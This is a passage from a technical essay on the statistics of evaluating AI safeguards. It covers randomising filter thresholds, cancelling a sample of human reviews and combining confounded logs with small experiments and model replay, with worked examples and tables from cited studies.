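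The company could also add safeguards at random, for example by reviewing a random 800 of the 4,000 risky requests that reviewers passed over. If review cuts their failure rate from 10% to 2%, this experiment prevents 64 failures and takes only the reviewers' time. The results help estimate the failure rate with review everywhere, but the estimate without review stays at 2.8% because the company learns nothing new about the 16,000.

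A company introducing a new safeguard can get a better estimate by first switching it on for a random half of accounts. The other half are no worse off than before, and the company can see from them what happens with the kinds of request that the safeguard will later always stop.

The company can also randomise only the requests that score near the filter's threshold. The earlier filter diverted the 5,000 requests that scored above 0.8, which left a five-point range for the failure rate without the filter. Suppose the main model would fail on 12% of the 3,000 requests scoring 0.8 to 0.9. If the filter lets through a random 10% of these, the main model answers 300 requests and fails on about 36. The range shrinks to about two points, roughly 0.5% to 2.5%, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 2,000 requests scoring above 0.9, which the filter still diverts.

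Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a precedent from fraud detection, where the payment company Stripe evaluates a model that blocks suspicious payments. Nobody learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent, so a simple solution is to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would have blocked and count each one 20 times. In an invented example, 4,000 of 5,000 such payments prove fraudulent, so the model identifies about 80,000 frauds. It misses another 10,000 that score below the cutoff, so it catches about 89% of all frauds.

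Manapat prefers to let through more payments just above the cutoff and very few with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. This concentrates the experiment where the model is least certain and keeps losses within a fixed budget, such as $10,000 a month. The company has to wait for the outcomes, since cardholders may take weeks or months to dispute a charge.

In the filter example, letting through 1% of the highest-scoring requests would mean 20 requests and about six failures. This would replace the two-point range with an estimate of 1.1% and a margin of error of about 0.4 points. But a fraud budget works because losses from fraud can be measured in money. If one answer could help someone make a weapon, a company may reasonably refuse to let any such request through and accept the wider range.

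Owen and Varian calculate what an experiment near a threshold gives up. They rank people from lowest to highest, treat the top group, leave the bottom group untreated and randomise a share $\Delta$ in the middle. They assume that half of the people get the treatment and that the outcome follows a straight line along the ranking, with one line for treated people and another for untreated people. The precision of the estimated effect, relative to a design with a cutoff and no randomisation, is

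$$1 + 3\Delta^2(2-\Delta^2).$$

The loss from treating the wrong people grows with $\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the fraction of people randomised. Randomising everyone is four times as precise as the plain cutoff, and randomising only the middle half is 2.3 times as precise as the cutoff. Randomising the middle half causes a quarter of the loss of a full trial.

This benefit depends on assuming straight lines, which let the analyst extend results from the middle to everyone else. Without that assumption, a plain cutoff reveals the effect only at the cutoff. When Owen and Varian allowed curved lines, the cutoff design became far less precise, especially at the extremes. In the filter's log, failure rates rose more and more steeply as scores increased, which suggests a curve. As with Stripe's rare exceptions, giving the top and bottom groups a small chance of the opposite treatment would allow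 an analysis that doesn't rely on straight lines.

### Using the log to make the experiment more precise

An experiment with 800 requests is much smaller than the log, so it is tempting to combine them. Suppose an analyst averages the two estimates for the reviewed risky requests, giving the log a weight of $\lambda$. If the variances are $V_E$ for the experiment and $V_L$ for the log, and the log's bias is $b$, the expected squared error is smallest at

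$$\lambda = \frac{V_E}{V_E + V_L + b^2}.$$

In the pilot, the log's estimate is 10% and the true rate is 20%, so the best weight for the log is about 2%. If the log were off by one percentage point instead of ten, the best weight would be 62%.

Nobody knows $b$ in practice. *Cross-Validated Causal Inference* (2025) chooses the weight by holding out part of the experiment, combining the rest with the log, and checking how well the result matches the held-out part. A badly biased log then gets little weight, although a small experiment may not detect the bias reliably.

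*Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jung and Yang, 2026) avoids this risk with the doubly robust formula, which uses log outcomes only to make predictions and then corrects them with the experiment. In the pilot, the predictions from the log give a failure rate of 10% for the reviewed risky requests. In the 800 cancelled reviews, these predictions are 10 percentage points too low on average, so the corrected estimate is 20%. Predictions that distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones make the estimate more precise, because they leave less of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

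They tested the method on simulated outcomes, with 15,000 heavily confounded log records and a trial of 300 to 3,000 people. Across 45 settings, the method's mean squared error was 0.40 to 1.00 times that of the trial alone. The gain was generally larger for smaller trials, and at 3,000 people the ratio was 0.77 to 1.00. Pooling the records without correction gave errors 8.6 to 184 times as large as the trial's.

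### A theorem about experiments and replay

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) add replay to the combination in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*. They want to compare language models when users choose the model themselves. A reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries highly, so the ratings partly reflect who chose the model.

The analysis assumes an evaluator has three sources of data. The first is a large but confounded log. The second is a small experiment that assigns models at random and records the outcomes. The third is a simulator that replays any of the models on stored requests, which produces outputs but no outcomes.

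Let $X$ be the request and its recorded context, $A$ the model, $M$ its output and $Y$ the outcome, scored from 0 to 1. Let $U$ be everything relevant about the user that is not recorded in the log. The model can affect the outcome only through its output. The theorem then requires five assumptions.

1. The experiment assigns models at random, so $A$ is unrelated to $U$.
2. Replay produces each output as often as real use would, and only outputs that could also have appeared in the experiment.
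3. Every source measures the same outcome, and a given user reacts to a given output in the same way however the model was chosen.
4. Once the request and the model are fixed, $U$ has no influence on the output.
5. The experiment's requests come from the population that the evaluator wants to know about.

Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average outcome in the experiment when request $x$ gets output $m$, and let $p_{\text{sim}}(m \mid x,a)$ be the probability that replaying model $a$ produces that output. Then

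$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(a)\mid X=x] &= \sum_m P(M(a)=m \mid x)\; E[Y(a)\mid x, M(a)=m] \\
&= \sum_m p_{\text{sim}}(m\mid x,a)\; E[Y(a)\mid x, M(a)=m] \\
&= \sum_m p_{\text{sim}}(m\mid x,a)\; r^*(x,m).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line follows from the assumption about replay. The third line holds because users who got output $m$ in the experiment are typical of everyone who sends request $x$ (by random assignment and the fourth assumption) and would react the same way outside the experiment (by the third assumption). Averaging over requests gives the model's overall value, by the fifth assumption.

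The log doesn't appear in the formula. It can help an analyst estimate $r^*$ from a small experiment, but no log is large enough to replace the experiment.

For models in the experiment, random assignment already makes each model's average outcome an unbiased estimate. But if an experiment spreads 200 labels over 20 models, each model has only about ten. Separating outputs from outcomes helps because every label can then improve the estimates for every model.

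### How much the labels helped

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of estimating $r^*$ on 48 news articles, each with stored summaries from 20 systems. A language model graded the summaries, and the researchers invented four types of user who weighted qualities such as accuracy and brevity differently. The researchers built the logs and experiments by resampling the summaries, so the benchmark compares estimators but doesn't test the theorem directly.

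Each method recommended a system for every held-out article. The table gives the *regret*, which is the average difference in score between the best system and the recommended one.

| Method | 2,000 log records, 20 labels | 2,000 log records, 200 labels | 20,000 log records, 20 labels | 20,000 log records, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
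| Both, with a cross-validated weight | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |
| Log, corrected by the experiment | 0.0200 | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 |
| Experiment, using features learned from the log | 0.0330 | 0.0184 | 0.0365 | 0.0124 |

Using the log helped with 20 labels, but with 200 the experiment alone was slightly better than any method that used the log. The differences are small, and some are probably noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, yet its regret with 20 labels was 0.0170 in one column and 0.0140 in the other. That difference can only come from the random draws, and it is about as large as the advantage of using the log.

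The result also depended on how the researchers scored the summaries. When they made the score closer to pass or fail, the experiment-only method had an average regret of 0.038, compared with 0.042 for the cross-validated combination. This result is more relevant to failure rates, which also measure pass-or-fail outcomes. On a coding benchmark, features such as the size of a code change helped when the score rewarded tidy changes, but not when it mostly rewarded fixing the bug.

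The doubly robust correction had mixed effects. The next table gives the typical error in each system's estimated average score, with 20,000 log records and 100 to 800 labels.

| Method | Without correction | With doubly robust correction |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Both, with a cross-validated weight | 0.048 | 0.054 |
| Experiment, using features learned from the log | 0.020 | 0.056 |
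| Experiment only | 0.084 | 0.161 |

The correction helped the log-only method because it uses the experiment to remove confounding from log-based predictions. Predictions fitted to the experiment don't have this confounding, so the correction mostly added noise to them. With 100 labels and 20 systems, it relied on about five labels per system. With 800 labels, it also helped the cross-validated combination, reducing the error from 0.048 to 0.033.

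### From models to safeguards

Applying the theorem to safeguards is an analogy, in which $A$ is the safeguard setting and $M$ is everything the user receives, including any refusal or notice. A filter with a fallback model fits this analogy well if the log stores all the filter's inputs. Moving the filter's cutoff changes which of the two models answers some requests. An experiment that randomly assigned requests to the main model's answer or the fallback's could therefore help evaluate many cutoffs, as long as it covered the requests whose treatment would change. Dividing 800 labels between two settings also leaves more for each than dividing them among 20 models.

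The method works less well with human reviewers. A company can't replay a reviewer's decisions, and a reviewer who edits answers after seeing an unlogged account warning violates the fourth assumption. Estimating the failure rate without review avoids both problems, because no reviewer then affects the answers.

With replay, the experiment can cancel fewer reviews and still be as informative. Suppose a grader labels each answer detailed or vague. Among the experiment's 800 unreviewed answers, 140 of the 200 detailed ones lead to harm, compared with 20 of the 600 vague ones. The company can grade the unreviewed versions of all 16,000 answers, so it no longer has to estimate the share of detailed answers from the 800. The standard error falls from 1.4 to 1.0 percentage points. Cancelling about 380 reviews would then be as informative as cancelling 800 without replay, and would cause about 69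 extra failures instead of 144.

### Conversations and long tasks

Jin and Syrgkanis limit their theorem to a single request and response because the fourth assumption generally fails in longer exchanges. Suppose a student and an attacker send the same first message and get the same answer. The student may stop there, while the attacker asks for more detail, so the later outputs depend on the hidden difference between the two people. The same problem arises when an agent's early actions change what it sees later, and Frauen and colleagues describe evaluating such sequences of decisions as an open challenge.

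A company can still randomise whole conversations and record how each one ends. This doesn't need the fourth assumption, but it loses the extra precision from replay and has fewer independent cases. If the 800 requests came from 200 conversations and 20% of those ended badly, the standard error would be 2.8 percentage points instead of 1.4. When users can try again in a new conversation, the company should randomise by account, which leaves even fewer independent cases.

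For agents, the timing of the random choice also matters. If the company chooses at the start of each run whether to leave it unsupervised, with a 5% chance, each unsupervised run counts as 20 in the estimate. If it instead cancels each intervention separately with a 5% chance, a run that would have had three interventions has all of them cancelled only once in 8,000 times.
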